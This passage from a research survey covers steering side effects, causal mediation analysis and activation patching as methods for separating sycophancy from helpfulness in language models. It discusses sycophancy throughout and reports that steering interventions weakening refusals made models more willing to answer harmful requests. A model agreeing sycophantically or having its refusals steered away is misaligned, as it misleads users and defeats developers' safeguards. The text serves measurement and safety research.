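When Mueller and colleagues steered two features at once, the effects were almost perfectly additive, with the sum of the separate effects accounting for 98–100% of the variation in the combined effect. They trained the sparse shift autoencoders on the final layer, where they also applied the probe. If they also steered there, only linear operations came between steering and measurement, which would explain the additivity. The result is more informative for the other autoencoders, which worked on a middle layer, because it shows that the later layers responded almost linearly to pairs of interventions.

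### What a correlation of 1.0 meant

The stability of sparse shift autoencoders at 1.0 doesn't show that they can separate concepts that always occur together, because sentiment and domain did not always change together in the training data. The procedure made a growing share of science sentences positive but kept an even mix of sentiments in the other three domains.

On that description, even the highest setting included both positive and neutral news sentences, so a pair could differ in sentiment alone. It also included positive sentences from both science and news, so a pair could differ in domain alone. If a quarter of the sentences are about science and all of those are positive, the ordinary correlation between the labels "science" and "positive" is only about 0.58. Such data can still meet the sparse shift autoencoder's requirement that concepts sometimes vary separately.

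The researchers also left the language models unchanged and used correlated data only for the probes and autoencoders. The experiment therefore shows that a method can tolerate a sample of sentences in which concepts are correlated. It does not test methods on a model that has itself learned two traits together, as may happen when raters reward sycophancy and helpfulness at the same time.

A stable detection score does not guarantee stable steering either. In sample outputs, steering with features that other kinds of autoencoder had learned from data with a correlation of 1.0 tended to change several concepts. Mueller and colleagues had Gemma continue "Once upon a time" while they steered it towards science. When they used a feature learned from uncorrelated data, the story was about a little girl with a rare genetic disorder. When they used one learned at a correlation of 1.0, the story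 was about a "brave little girl" with a heart condition, which suggests that the feature also added some positive sentiment.

### Why a feature that tracks one concept can change several

Detection uses an autoencoder's encoder, which determines when a feature is active, whereas steering adds the feature's decoder direction. Suppose the first number in an activation represents voice, the second represents sentiment, and passive sentences add (2, 0). An autoencoder could represent this with two features that are both active on every passive sentence, one adding (1, 0.5) and the other (1, −0.5). Together they reconstruct the activation exactly, and whether each is active depends only on voice, but steering with just one of them also changes sentiment. Each concept in this experiment was spread over about ten features, so some of the side effects may have arisen this way.

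Later layers can also use a feature's direction for something other than what activates it. Earlier work found that most features that detect a concept in a text do not control it in the model's output. Mueller and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with features chosen for their estimated effect on the final probe. The effects were much larger, but selectivity and independence were slightly lower, so choosing features that control the output was not enough to make them selective.

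The steering strength may also be a cause, because five times the largest observed activation is far outside a feature's normal range. Guo and colleagues' gradient-based predictions mostly failed at a similar distance.

Near-perfect additivity rules out only interference between features. The effects of two features can add up perfectly even when each feature changes both voice and sentiment, so a researcher can't conclude from additivity that either feature affects only one concept.

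### A matrix for 67 behaviours

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) tested steering in conditions closer to chatbot use than generated sentences and a probe. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, they built cross-effect matrices from replies to 96 prompts, including coding problems, angry complaints and borderline requests. They computed difference-in-means directions for 67 behaviours in each of three models. Depending on the model, 47 to 52 of these directions reliably changed the intended behaviour. A judge model rated every reply for all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

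Depending on the model, 33% to 50% of the possible side effects were statistically significant, or about 22 to 33 for each behaviour steered. The typical significant effect was 0.20–0.25 points. In a small check, steering in random directions changed scores by about 0.007 points, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the side effects.

Many of the side effects followed one pattern, in which steering made replies either more elaborate, with more initiative, explanation and examples, or terser. This pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in the matrix, but about half of the significant side effects remained largely unchanged after the researchers removed it. A shared pattern this large would make it hard to cancel side effects by combining interventions, because many rows of the matrix are close to proportional.

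In replies without steering, the strongest pattern accounted for only 9–10% of the variation in the same scores. So the behaviours that steering changed together did not generally occur together in ordinary replies, which means these side effects arose without strongly correlated labels.

Overlap between trait directions did not explain the side effects well either. Even the best variant of cosine similarity accounted for at most 23% of their variation. One reason is that cosine similarity is symmetric, while side effects often are not. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made replies disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made them less thorough. Among pairs of traits that significantly affected each other, 18–26% had effects with opposite signs.

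The behaviour being measured accounted for 34–49% of the variation in the size of side effects, while the behaviour being steered accounted for only 5–15%. Some behaviours are easier to disturb than others, so a developer could test those first.

### Side effects on sycophancy and other safety traits

Sycophancy seems to be one of the traits that are easy to disturb. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, assembled 18 datasets covering nine areas of safety, which they call perspectives:

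- refusal of harmful requests
- explicit bias and implicit bias
- intrinsic hallucination (contradicting a supplied text) and extrinsic hallucination (making up facts)
- social behaviours, which include sycophancy, favouring the developer's brand, posing as human and prolonging conversations
- reasoning
- epistemic integrity, which covers common misconceptions and distorting what a user wrote
- normative judgement, which covers everyday morality and political views

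They applied five steering methods to Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. In the main experiments they steered the first five perspectives and measured the effects on all nine, including sycophancy, which they did not steer. The effect of steering one trait on another often differs from the effect in the reverse direction, so a developer can't use these results to predict what reducing sycophancy would do to other traits. The closest evidence on that comes from Vennemeyer and colleagues, who selectively steered agreement and praise.

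Two formulas summarise the results. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is usually better.

effectiveness = average of (steered score − original score) / (1 − original score)

entanglement = √(average of (steered score − original score)²)

The first average covers the datasets for the perspective being steered, and the second covers all the others. Raising a score from 0.80 to 0.90 closes half the gap to 1, so effectiveness is 0.5. If three other scores change by 0.02, −0.10 and 0.04, entanglement is about 0.063. Squaring the changes gives the largest one most of the weight. Siu and colleagues adjust only effectiveness for the room left to improve. If they did the same for entanglement, a rise from 0.99 to 1 would count as much as a rise from 0 to 1.

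Social behaviours and normative judgement generally changed most, while reasoning changed by less than two percentage points. In the worst case, a social behaviour deteriorated by 76%. An intervention that weakened refusals did the most damage. It changed social behaviours by 12.9 points, almost entirely for the worse, and significantly increased sycophancy. Steering against hallucination changed social behaviours by 4.2 points and steering against bias changed them by 3.7 points, and some of those changes were improvements.

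Across all the experiments, 515 side effects were harmful and 343 were beneficial. The harmful ones were larger, and accounted for 84% of the sum of the squared side effects. This count leaves out political views, where neither direction is an improvement.

Political views changed most unpredictably. Steering against intrinsic hallucination made Gemma agree more often with left-leaning statements and Llama with right-leaning ones. The shifts under hallucination steering ranged from 28% leftward to 25% rightward.

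But users may not see these political shifts. The test asked models to choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning opinion, and under the standard settings Gemma gave no valid answer 35% of the time and Llama 67%. Siu and colleagues therefore compared the probabilities that each model assigned to the two options. If a model would rarely give either answer, a large shift in their probabilities is evidence of a change inside the model, but weaker evidence of a change in its behaviour.

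They suggest that side effects arise because models store more concepts than they have dimensions, so unrelated concepts share the same neurons. They did not test this hypothesis.

### Baselines and judges

Scores near a limit complicate both formulas. A model that scores 0.95 before steering can improve by at most 5 points but can get much worse, which may explain part of the imbalance between harmful and beneficial side effects. Noise also matters more, because at 0.95 a one-point change counts as an effectiveness of 0.2.

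The effectiveness of steering against bias stayed below 20%, which Siu and colleagues attribute to high baselines. But the formula for effectiveness already divides by the room left for improvement, so a high baseline would explain the result only if the remaining errors were unusually hard to correct or if some of them were mistakes in the dataset.

The sycophancy score has further limits. It comes from 110 prompts, with replies capped at 64 tokens. GPT-4o judged whether each reply showed even slight dishonesty that reinforced the user's "echo chambers and filter bubbles", which is not the same as agreeing with a false claim. On the datasets for such behaviours, GPT-4o's agreement with human annotators averaged 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.86 and 0.92 for the judges of two other datasets in the benchmark. Siu and colleagues advise treating the results on these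 behaviours as indicative trends.

Random judging errors make real effects look smaller. If a judge flags 85% of sycophantic replies and 10% of the others, a true increase of 20 percentage points appears as 15. Confusing one trait with another is more serious, because a judge that mistakes warmth for sycophancy would report a change in sycophancy even if steering changed only warmth.

Agreement between two judge models doesn't show that their ratings are accurate, since both may make the same mistake. In Ong and colleagues' study, a second judge from another model family ranked replies almost identically, with a correlation of 0.93. Yet when one of the researchers rated 20 replies for each of 15 behaviours, the judge met the agreed standard on only four behaviours, though this was a small sample from a single rater. The weak pattern in unsteered replies is somewhat reassuring, because a judge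 that constantly confused elaborate behaviours with one another should have produced a strong pattern there too.

### How hard to steer

A direction's selectivity depends on the steering strength. Suppose that doubling the strength raises the intended effect only from 8 to 10 points, because the trait is nearly at its limit, but raises a side effect from 1 to 4. Selectivity then falls from 8 to 2.5. A method tested at a low strength can therefore look more selective than an equally good method tested at a high one.

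Comparing methods at the same intended effect is fairer. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* by testing 23 methods on two Gemma models over a range of strengths. Side effects generally grew with the intended effect. No activation-steering method made either model express the target concept more strongly than a written prompt did, unless it also caused greater side effects overall. When instructions were in other languages, the intended effect often survived, but replies became less fluent and less relevant. The 500 target concepts came from a list of autoencoder features, so the comparison with prompting may differ for sycophancy.

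Ong and colleagues limited the steering strength for each behaviour to a range in which the text stayed normal. Within that range, effects were nearly proportional to strength, with small but real departures. Siu and colleagues instead discarded any intervention that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much. Without this filter, steering against hallucination was more effective, but entanglement often more than doubled. Because side effects depend on such choices, *Steering Externalities* (2026) recommends repeating safety tests whenever a developer changes the steering vector, the layer or the strength.

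### Steering only when it is needed

**Conditional steering** also limits side effects, by intervening only when the prompt's activations resemble those of a chosen type of prompt. If steering lowers a score by 12 points and switches on for a tenth of unrelated prompts, the average score across all unrelated prompts falls by about 1.2 points.

In Siu and colleagues' tests, conditional steering usually gave a better trade-off than steering every prompt. It was typically the most effective setting against hallucination, with only slightly more entanglement. It did worse against bias because the prompts about bias resembled ordinary instructions, so the steering switched on when it should not have. Some side effects also remained. Conditionally steering Llama against intrinsic hallucination still made it more willing to answer harmful requests, more explicitly biased and worse at moral judgements.

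The benchmark suits conditional steering because it measures side effects on prompts about other subjects, but the most important side effects of steering sycophancy occur in the same conversations as the trait. A condition that detects when a user has stated an opinion would leave requests to summarise a report unsteered, but it would trigger steering whether the user was right or wrong. Genuine agreement would be as exposed to steering as it is without the condition, unless the condition could also detect false claims. Steering a flattering reply can also make it less helpful.

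Developers can also protect particular behaviours. In *STR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a replacement for part of one layer so that steering would disturb safety behaviour less, and the protection carried over to safety datasets not used in training. *OPIUM* (2026) adjusts the steering vector instead. Both approaches require the developer to specify in advance what to protect, and *OPIUM* notes that its method may fail when the steered and protected behaviours are entangled in meaning. For example, if a developer steers a model towards another language and protects its original English refusals, the protection may push the model back towards English. Similarly, protecting helpfulness could push a model back towards sycophancy if the protected examples are mostly agreeable replies, so the developer would need to include replies that help the user by disagreeing.

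## Causal mediation with two linked traits

Steering one trait often changes another, which makes it harder to tell what causes a model to agree with a user. If a user's opinion makes a model more sycophantic, and sycophancy makes it more helpful, then part of sycophancy's influence on the answer passes through helpfulness. It isn't obvious whether to attribute that part to sycophancy or to helpfulness. Epidemiologists have the same problem when a treatment affects a disease through two linked causes. They use **causal mediation analysis**, which divides a cause's effect among the variables that transmit it, called mediators.

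Let T be 1 if the user states an opinion and 0 otherwise. S and H are internal variables for sycophancy and helpfulness, such as how far an activation extends along two directions. Y is the log-odds that the model gives the answer the user favours. S, H and Y are all 0 in a conversation without an opinion. Suppose that

S = T

H = 0.5·T + 0.6·S

Y = 0.2·T + 0.7·S + 0.5·H.

The numbers are invented, but the structure is plausible. The opinion affects both traits, sycophancy also affects helpfulness, and all three affect the answer.

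### Four paths from an opinion to an answer

Mediation analysis defines effects using **potential outcomes**, the values that variables would take if someone set a condition, even if that condition never occurs. With an opinion, S would be 1 and H would be 1.1. The definitions also allow mixed conditions, such as an opinion combined with the values S and H would have had without the opinion.

The **total effect** is the change in Y when the user adds an opinion and everything inside the model responds, which is 0.2 + 0.7 + 0.55 = 1.45. The **direct effect** is the 0.2 rise in Y when the user adds the opinion but S and H stay at 0. The **joint indirect effect** is the 1.25 rise in Y when the opinion is present throughout and S and H change together from their values without the opinion to their values with it. A **path-specific effect** is the effect along a single route, and here it equals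 the product of the coefficients along that route.

| Path | Calculation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion → answer | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Opinion → sycophancy → answer | 1 × 0.7 | 0.70 |
| Opinion → helpfulness → answer | 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Opinion → sycophancy → helpfulness → answer | 1 × 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.30 |

### The path that gets counted twice

Researchers often study one mediator at a time. Moving S from 0 to 1 and letting H respond changes Y by 0.7 + 0.3, or 1.0. Moving H from 0 to 1.1 changes Y by 0.55. Both results are correct, but their sum of 1.55 exceeds the joint indirect effect of 1.25 because each includes the 0.3 from the path that runs through both traits.

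The two results are 69% and 38% of the total effect. A sum above 100% is a warning that the mediators affect each other, interact, or compete with another path that works in the opposite direction. Double counting can also occur when the sum is below 100%. If the direct effect were 1.0 instead of 0.2, the shares would be 44% and 24%, but the double counting would be the same. Comparing the sum of the separate effects with the joint effect would reveal it in both cases.

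Causal studies of genes and disease face the same problem. *Mendelian randomisation for mediation analysis* simulated cases in which one mediator caused another. Analysing each mediator separately and adding up the results counted the second mediator's effect twice, while adjusting for all the mediators together estimated the direct effect without bias.

If the order of the mediators is known, a researcher can avoid double counting by adding them in sequence. Sycophancy comes first here, so it is credited with 1.0, and helpfulness with the 0.25 it adds. Crediting helpfulness first would give it its full 0.55 and leave 0.7 for sycophancy. As with projection, the order determines which trait is credited with the shared part. Each division suits a different decision. A developer who has already removed the opinion's effect on sycophancy would gain only another 0.25 by removing its effect on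 helpfulness, but one who started with helpfulness would gain 0.55.

### Shares that depend on the reference state

Now suppose that sycophancy and helpfulness reinforce each other, so that

Y = 0.2·T + 0.7·S + 0.5·H + 0.5·S·H.

The total effect rises to 2.0. The effect of a path now depends on whether the other paths are already active. One way to calculate a path's effect is to give each path its own copy of T and change the copies from 0 to 1 one at a time. If the direct path from sycophancy to the answer changes first, H is still 0 and the path adds 0.7. If it changes last, H is already 1.1 and the path adds 0.7 + 0.55 = 1.25.

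| Path | Sycophancy → answer first | Sycophancy → answer last | Average over all orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion → answer | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.200 |
| Opinion → sycophancy → answer | 0.70 | 1.25 | 0.975 |
| Opinion → helpfulness → answer | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Opinion → sycophancy → helpfulness → answer | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.450 |
| *Total* | *2.00* | *2.00* | *2.000* |

The path through sycophancy alone accounts for 35% of the total in one column and 62.5% in the next, although the model is the same.

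In *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2014) count the ways to divide the total effect among paths. With two ordered mediators there are four paths, and each path has eight possible effects, depending on which of the other three are switched on. Of all the ways to choose one effect per path, exactly 24 add up to the total effect, one for each order in which the paths can be switched on. They also propose a weighted average of the 24, which amounts to the Shapley value applied to paths, but they know of no intuitive interpretation for it when there is more than one mediator.

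The choice of division matters only if the variables interact. When Daniel and colleagues studied how heavy drinking raised the blood pressure of 1,275 Russian men, they found little evidence of interaction, and all 24 ways of dividing the effect gave similar results. Drinking raised systolic pressure by 7.6 mmHg on average. The part that passed only through a liver enzyme was between 2.9 and 3.1 mmHg in every division.

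Interactions are probably more common in language models, partly because they depend on the scale used to measure the outcome. Suppose two traits each raise the log-odds of agreement by 1, starting from 2. They don't interact on that scale. In percentages, however, adding the first trait raises agreement from 88% to 95%, while adding the second raises it only to 98%.

A researcher therefore has to choose the reference state that matches the question. The relevant figure is 1.25 for predicting what would happen if sycophancy stopped influencing a model's answers to users who state opinions, because helpfulness is already raised in those conversations. It is 0.7 for predicting what sycophancy would do on its own in an otherwise neutral conversation.

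### What conversations alone can identify

Suppose a researcher has a large collection of conversations with T, S, H and Y measured in each, but can't intervene. A quantity is **identified** if the data and the stated assumptions allow only one value for it. In the example as written, almost nothing is identified except the total effect. S always equals T, so a regression can't separate their coefficients. Mediation analysis needs **overlap**: the relevant values of the mediators must occur both with and without an opinion. The rest of this example therefore assumes that S and H each also have independent random variation with variance 1.

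The analysis also requires no unmeasured confounding, meaning no hidden variable that affects both T and a mediator, T and Y, or a mediator and Y. Adding opinions to randomly chosen prompts prevents the confounding that involves T. But as Nguyen, Schmid and colleagues (2022) point out in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis*, randomising the cause doesn't randomise the mediators, so a hidden variable could still affect both a mediator and Y.

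Helpfulness has this problem when a researcher studies it alone, because S affects both H and Y. Leaving S out of the regression of Y on T and H raises the coefficient on H from 0.5 to 0.81, and the estimated effect through helpfulness from 0.55 to 0.89. Sycophancy doesn't have this problem because H comes after it, so a regression of Y on T and S correctly gives an effect of 1.0.

Adding S to the regression restores the coefficient of 0.5 but doesn't identify every effect. *Causal mediation analysis with one or multiple mediators* (Abécassis, Zenati et al., 2025) reports that when one mediator affects another, the joint effect is identified, and so is the part that goes through only the later mediator. These are 1.25 and 0.25 in the example. Identifying the whole effect through helpfulness requires stronger assumptions, because its definition uses two values of S in the same conversation.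 It uses the value S has with the opinion for S's direct effect on the answer, and the value S has without the opinion for S's effect on H.

No conversation in the data can show the value of S both with and without an opinion. Daniel and colleagues explain that the data therefore don't show how closely the two values are related. A conversation in which S would have been unusually high without an opinion may or may not be one in which it is unusually high with one. They suggest repeating the calculation for a range of assumed correlations, from 0 to 1. The correlation does not affect the averages in the linear example, but it can matter once the traits interact.

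Even an analysis with one mediator usually relies on a **cross-world assumption**, which links two conditions that can't both occur. Among conversations with the same measured background, the value the mediator would have had without the opinion must not help predict how the answer would respond to the mediator when the opinion is present. In medicine, no experiment can test this, because a patient can't be treated and untreated at the same time.

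### When a hidden cause links the traits

Two traits can also be correlated without either affecting the other. For example, a friendly tone in the user's message might raise both S and H. *Causal mediation analysis in presence of multiple mediators uncausally related* (Jérolon, Baglietto and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes this case from independent mediators and from mediators where one causes the other. Even if the common cause is unmeasured, the data can identify the direct effect and the joint indirect effect, because the two mediators together carry all of the hidden variable's influence on the outcome. Identifying the indirect effect through each mediator requires further assumptions.

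Jérolon and colleagues explain why Imai and Yamamoto's earlier proposal to analyse unrelated mediators in parallel fails in this situation. The hidden cause affects the answer through both S and H, so it confounds the effect of each through the other. To obtain separate effects, they assume that the correlation between the mediators is the same whichever value of the treatment governs each of them, and then simulate the missing combinations. The assumption would be wrong for sycophancy and helpfulness if a stated opinion made the two more strongly correlated.

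Appah, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of methods for mediation analysis with multiple correlated mediators*, applied six methods to the same American health data to see whether health behaviours explain the link between household income and high blood pressure, and reached different conclusions depending on the method. Smith, McClure and Long (2023), in *Path-specific causal decomposition analysis with multiple correlated mediator variables*, warn that fitting a separate model to each mediator can bias the separate effects when the mediators remain correlated after adjustment. They instead fit one model to all the mediators and allow for interactions between them.

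### Interventional effects as a weaker target

Researchers can avoid the cross-world assumption by asking an easier question, in which S takes a value drawn at random from conversations of the same kind instead of the value it would have had in this particular conversation. The results are called **interventional effects** because they describe what would happen if someone shifted the distribution of a mediator.

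Vansteelandt and Daniel (2017), in *Interventional effects for mediation analysis with multiple mediators*, define interventional effects that add up to the total effect. According to Nguyen and colleagues, interventional effects were not designed to do this. The four parts are a direct effect, an effect through each of the two mediators, and an effect that arises because the cause changes how the mediators depend on each other. When Vansteelandt and Daniel measure the effect through one mediator, they draw the other independently.

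In the linear example, the direct effect is 0.2, the effect through sycophancy is 0.7, the effect through helpfulness is 0.55, and the dependence term is 0. These add up to the total effect of 1.45, so nothing is counted twice. The method counts the path through both traits in the effect through helpfulness, because helpfulness is the last mediator on that path. Researchers don't need to know the order of the mediators to calculate these effects, and a hidden common cause of the mediators doesn't bias the estimates. They still have to rule out unmeasured confounding between the cause and each of the other variables, and between the mediators as a group and the outcome.

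Vansteelandt and Daniel used records of 29,580 English women with breast cancer to study why women in affluent areas were more likely to survive for a year. One mediator combined the woman's age and the stage of the cancer at diagnosis, and the other was whether she had major surgery. The table gives the results in percentage points.

| Part of the survival gap | In sequence | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
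| Not through either mediator | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Through age and stage | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Through surgery | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| Through the dependence of surgery on age and stage | – | 0.7 |
| *Total* | *2.8* | *2.8* |

The columns don't add up exactly because of rounding. The sequential analysis also had to assume that age, stage and surgery had no unmeasured common cause. The dependence term arises because women in poorer areas were much less likely to have major surgery if their cancer was advanced, and this pattern was weaker in affluent areas. A comparable term for a language model would be large if a stated opinion made helpfulness follow sycophancy more closely and the two traits also reinforced each other's effect on the answer.

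Interventional effects describe policies better than mechanisms. Vansteelandt and Daniel give the example of a programme to reduce smoking in pregnancy, where smoke exposure before birth causes asthma only in children with a certain genotype. If the programme worked only for mothers of children without that genotype, it would prevent no asthma by reducing smoking. Yet the interventional effect through smoking would not be zero, because it ignores which mothers smoked less. Similarly, the effect through S could be large even if the opinion raised S only in conversations where S doesn't influence the answer. A developer who plans to lower sycophancy everywhere may still want this number, since it predicts the result of that policy.

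### What becomes easier inside a network

Vig and colleagues used mediation analysis to study gender bias in language models in 2020. Such work led to a technique now called **activation patching**, which replaces an activation in one run of a model with the corresponding activation from another run. Chen and colleagues used it to trace the user's opinion.

Several of the statistical assumptions then hold by construction. The researcher decides whether the prompt contains an opinion. Before the model samples a word, its computation depends only on the prompt and its fixed weights, so no unmeasured outside variable can affect it. Setting S directly stops its usual causes from affecting it, including any that also affect H. If S is in an earlier layer than H, the model computes S first, so their order is known. The researcher can also compute the cross-world quantities, instead of assuming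 them, by running the same conversation with and without an opinion and combining activations from the two runs.

For example, to measure the direct effect of sycophancy on the answer, a researcher could run the prompt without an opinion and save S, then run it with an opinion and save H. The researcher would then run the prompt with the opinion again, replacing S with its saved value and holding H at its saved value. In the linear example, this would lower Y from 1.45 to 0.75, a drop of 0.7. The table gives the drops for several patches to the run with an opinion.

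| Reset to the value without an opinion | Drop in Y, linear example | Drop in Y, with interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, helpfulness free to respond | 1.00 | 1.55 |
| Sycophancy, helpfulness held fixed | 0.70 | 1.25 |
| Helpfulness | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| Both | 1.25 | 1.80 |

Sycophancy research already has two mediators that work in series. Chen and colleagues found early "opinion heads" that influence later "answer retrieval heads". The retrieval heads bring the chosen answer to the end of the prompt whether or not the user gives an opinion. If the user does give one, the signal from the opinion heads redirects the retrieval heads to the user's answer. Patching a retrieval head therefore captures some of the opinion heads' influence. Adding up the effects of single heads from both groups would count that route twice, like the path worth 0.3 in the example.

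### Inserting a component and removing it

A researcher can insert S from the run with an opinion into the run without one, or remove S from the run with an opinion by substituting its value from the other run. In the linear example, both patches change Y by 1.0. With the interaction, inserting S raises Y by 1.3 and removing it lowers Y by 1.55. The effects differ because H is higher when the prompt contains an opinion.

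Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the difference between the two results is an interaction between the patched component and everything that bypasses it. Transformers always have such a bypass because every layer adds to the residual stream, so information can go around any one component. The interaction is at most the product of how much the change of prompt moves the component, how much it moves the bypass, and how strongly the component's effect on the later layers' output depends on the bypass.

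They ranked a model's attention heads by their effects in each direction and compared the rankings on several tasks. In GPT-2 small, the rankings had a correlation of 0.996 when the prompts differed only in whether one noun was singular or plural. The correlation was 0.60 for the gender-bias task that Vig and colleagues had studied. On tasks with less similar prompts it was about 0.51, and it fell to between 0.10 and 0.15 in larger versions of GPT-2. Vig and colleagues had assumed no interaction, and their own measurements roughly agreed, probably because their prompts differed only in a pronoun.

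Prompt design therefore matters when studying sycophancy. Two prompts in which the user says the answer is B or C differ by a single letter. If only one prompt includes an opinion, they differ by a whole sentence, so the results of inserting and removing a component are likely to differ more. This second comparison may still be necessary, because the first can't reveal components that respond to the presence of an opinion regardless of its content.

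Inserting a component's output and removing it can each miss important components. Vaidyanathan and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Earlier work had found 26 heads involved in choosing "Mary", including "name mover" heads that copy the name to the end of the prompt. They measured the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names. Inserting one name mover's output into a run on a prompt with three different names raised this gap by 2.58, but removing it from the normal run lowered the gap by only 0.29. For some heads that detect the repeated name, inserting the output had almost no effect because the other heads they work with were not active, but removing it harmed the model's performance.

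### Backup and overdetermination

Suppose that either sycophancy or helpfulness is enough to make the model agree. Removing just one changes nothing because the other is still there. A researcher who patches only one at a time would conclude that neither matters, although removing both stops the agreement. Philosophers call such an outcome **overdetermined**. Inserting the traits one at a time leads to the opposite error, because each appears to produce the whole effect.

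Joint patching can detect both this problem and double counting. The **cross-interaction** of two components is the effect of removing both minus the sum of the effects of removing each alone. It is +1 in the overdetermined case if agreement counts as 1, and −0.3 in the linear example. A positive value suggests that one component can compensate for the loss of the other, while a negative value suggests that one works through the other. A value near zero could mean that the components are unrelated, or that both effects are present and cancel out.

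In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested 36 pairs, each made up of a head from one group and an earlier head that supplies that group with information, and found negative cross-interactions in all of them. They also found backup when they removed the name movers. The effect of one backup head rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and another's changed from harmful (−0.36) to helpful (0.24). But three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present, so researchers need to test each pair rather than rely on a head's label.

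Groups of components can also change roles. Removing the 26 heads in the name task lowered the score by 4.75, but removing all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raised the score by 1.44 when the 26 were working and lowered it by 1.08 when the 26 were removed. If helpfulness behaved like this, its effect measured in a sycophantic model could have the opposite sign once sycophancy was removed.

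Negative cross-interactions are easy to misread. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) removed attention heads and groups of neurons from medical language models, separately and together. In one model, AlphaMed-8B, the joint effect was about 24% smaller than the sum of the separate effects, which the paper interprets as redundancy. As the arithmetic for S and H shows, the gap could also arise because the heads may act partly through the neurons. The result comes from a single measurement that nobody has repeated, and the interactions in the other models were too small to interpret.

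Holding later components fixed tests more directly whether one component works through another. In the linear example, resetting S lowers Y by 1.0, but only by 0.7 if H is held fixed, so 30% of sycophancy's effect passes through helpfulness. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used this test on a head whose influence seemed to pass through four later heads. Fixing those four removed only about 3% of the head's effect. Fixing four control heads from the same layers increased it by about 4%, so the 3% is no larger than the change from fixing unrelated heads. The remaining influence could pass through many heads with small effects, through other parts of the layers, or directly through the residual stream.

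Sycophancy may be spread over many components, which makes joint tests harder. Jain and colleagues found that removing the ten most influential heads for their modes of sycophancy together had only 1.6–4.4% of the effect of removing the whole layer's output. Chen and colleagues found that the opinion signal involved more heads in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B than in Llama. Even ten heads have 1,023 non-empty subsets. Researchers cannot test every combination of so many components, so they have to decide in advance which groups to patch.

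### Choosing the variables and the patch

Even with perfect control over activations, S and H may be the wrong variables. If either direction also encodes a trait left out of the analysis, the measured effect may be accurate for that direction but not for the trait it is meant to represent.

The mediators can also depend on the cause. Chen and colleagues found nearly the same opinion heads when the user named an answer by letter, described it in other words, or proposed it after the model had already answered. Eight of the ten most influential early heads were the same each time. When the user only asked whether the model was sure, four of the ten were. Some of the new heads carried information about the model's original answer and seemed to suppress it. T therefore has to be a specific kind of pressure, because the way the effect of stated opinions divides among mediators may not hold for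 vague doubt.

A patch can also change more than its target. Suppose a patch meant to move sycophancy (S) from 0 to 1 also raises helpfulness (H) by 0.4, because the two directions are mixed. The outcome Y then rises by 1.2 instead of 1.0, and the researcher attributes the extra 0.2 to sycophancy when it came from helpfulness.

The joint effect is less vulnerable to this error. If S and H are directions in the same layer, a researcher can patch the whole plane that contains them. The mixed directions *a* + *b* and *b* span the same plane as *a* and *b*, so the patch is identical even if the researcher has separated the traits badly. It is still uncertain how to divide the joint effect and whether the plane includes everything relevant. Because the joint effect doesn't depend on separating the traits well, there is good reason to measure it first. If it is small, most of the opinion's influence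 bypasses both variables, and dividing the rest between them would explain little.

Finally, a patched run may combine activations that never occur together, such as H at 1.1 with S at 0. The result may then reveal little about ordinary behaviour, as with interventional Shapley values. This is another form of the cross-world problem, in which researchers can compute the answer but may not be able to interpret it. Replacing an activation with its average over many prompts has the same drawback because, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues note, there may be no input that produces that average.

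Researchers could avoid this by using real conversations that have the required combination of S and H. For example, if the user states an opinion but asks for blunt criticism, H might be high and S low. A researcher could copy both values together from such a conversation, so that at least these two would form a natural pair. Comparing the result with that of separate patches would show whether the artificial combination had distorted the model's response.

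## The assumptions a separation rests on and how to test them

A patch or a steering vector can change a model's answers exactly as a researcher predicted even if the researcher's explanation is wrong. Suppose adding a "sycophancy direction" makes a model accept 20 more false claims in every hundred. The direction might represent sycophancy, but it might instead represent agreement in general, a friendly tone that makes agreement more likely, or low confidence in the model's own answer. Any of the four could produce the increase, so the increase can't show which explanation is right.

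### What a successful check leaves open

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), who include two developers of sparse shift autoencoders, argue in *Position* that researchers should state three things alongside any claim about a model's internals.

- The **estimand** is the exact quantity that would answer the question. "How sycophantic this direction is" is too vague, but "the average change in agreement with false claims when we add this direction at layer 20" is an estimand.
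- The **intervention class** is the set of changes the researcher may make, such as adding any multiple of the direction at that layer.
- The **equivalence class** is the set of explanations that the available evidence cannot distinguish.

The equivalence class in the example has four members, and further measurements can rule some of them out. If the direction raises agreement in general, the model should also accept more true claims, unless it already accepted nearly all of them. If the direction lowers the model's confidence, its accuracy should also fall on questions where the user gives no opinion.

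Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. They also point out that a label depends on the examples used to assign it. If all the honest texts in a dataset are formal and all the dishonest ones are informal, a feature that tracks honesty could equally be called a formality feature. They therefore recommend reporting the comparison together with the label. For example, calling a direction computed from flattering and blunt replies "sycophancy" adds a claim that needs its own evidence.

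### Three levels of causal claim

Joshi and colleagues sort claims using Judea Pearl's causal ladder, whose levels are association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one level does not justify a claim at a higher one. All three levels apply when a user says that 18 − 12 is 5 and a model agrees, although it answers correctly when asked neutrally.

At the level of **association**, a researcher records one layer's activations in many such conversations and finds that they lie further along some direction when the model gives in. This shows that sycophantic agreement can be detected from that layer. But the model may not use this information, or a confident tone in the user's message may cause both the activation and the agreement.

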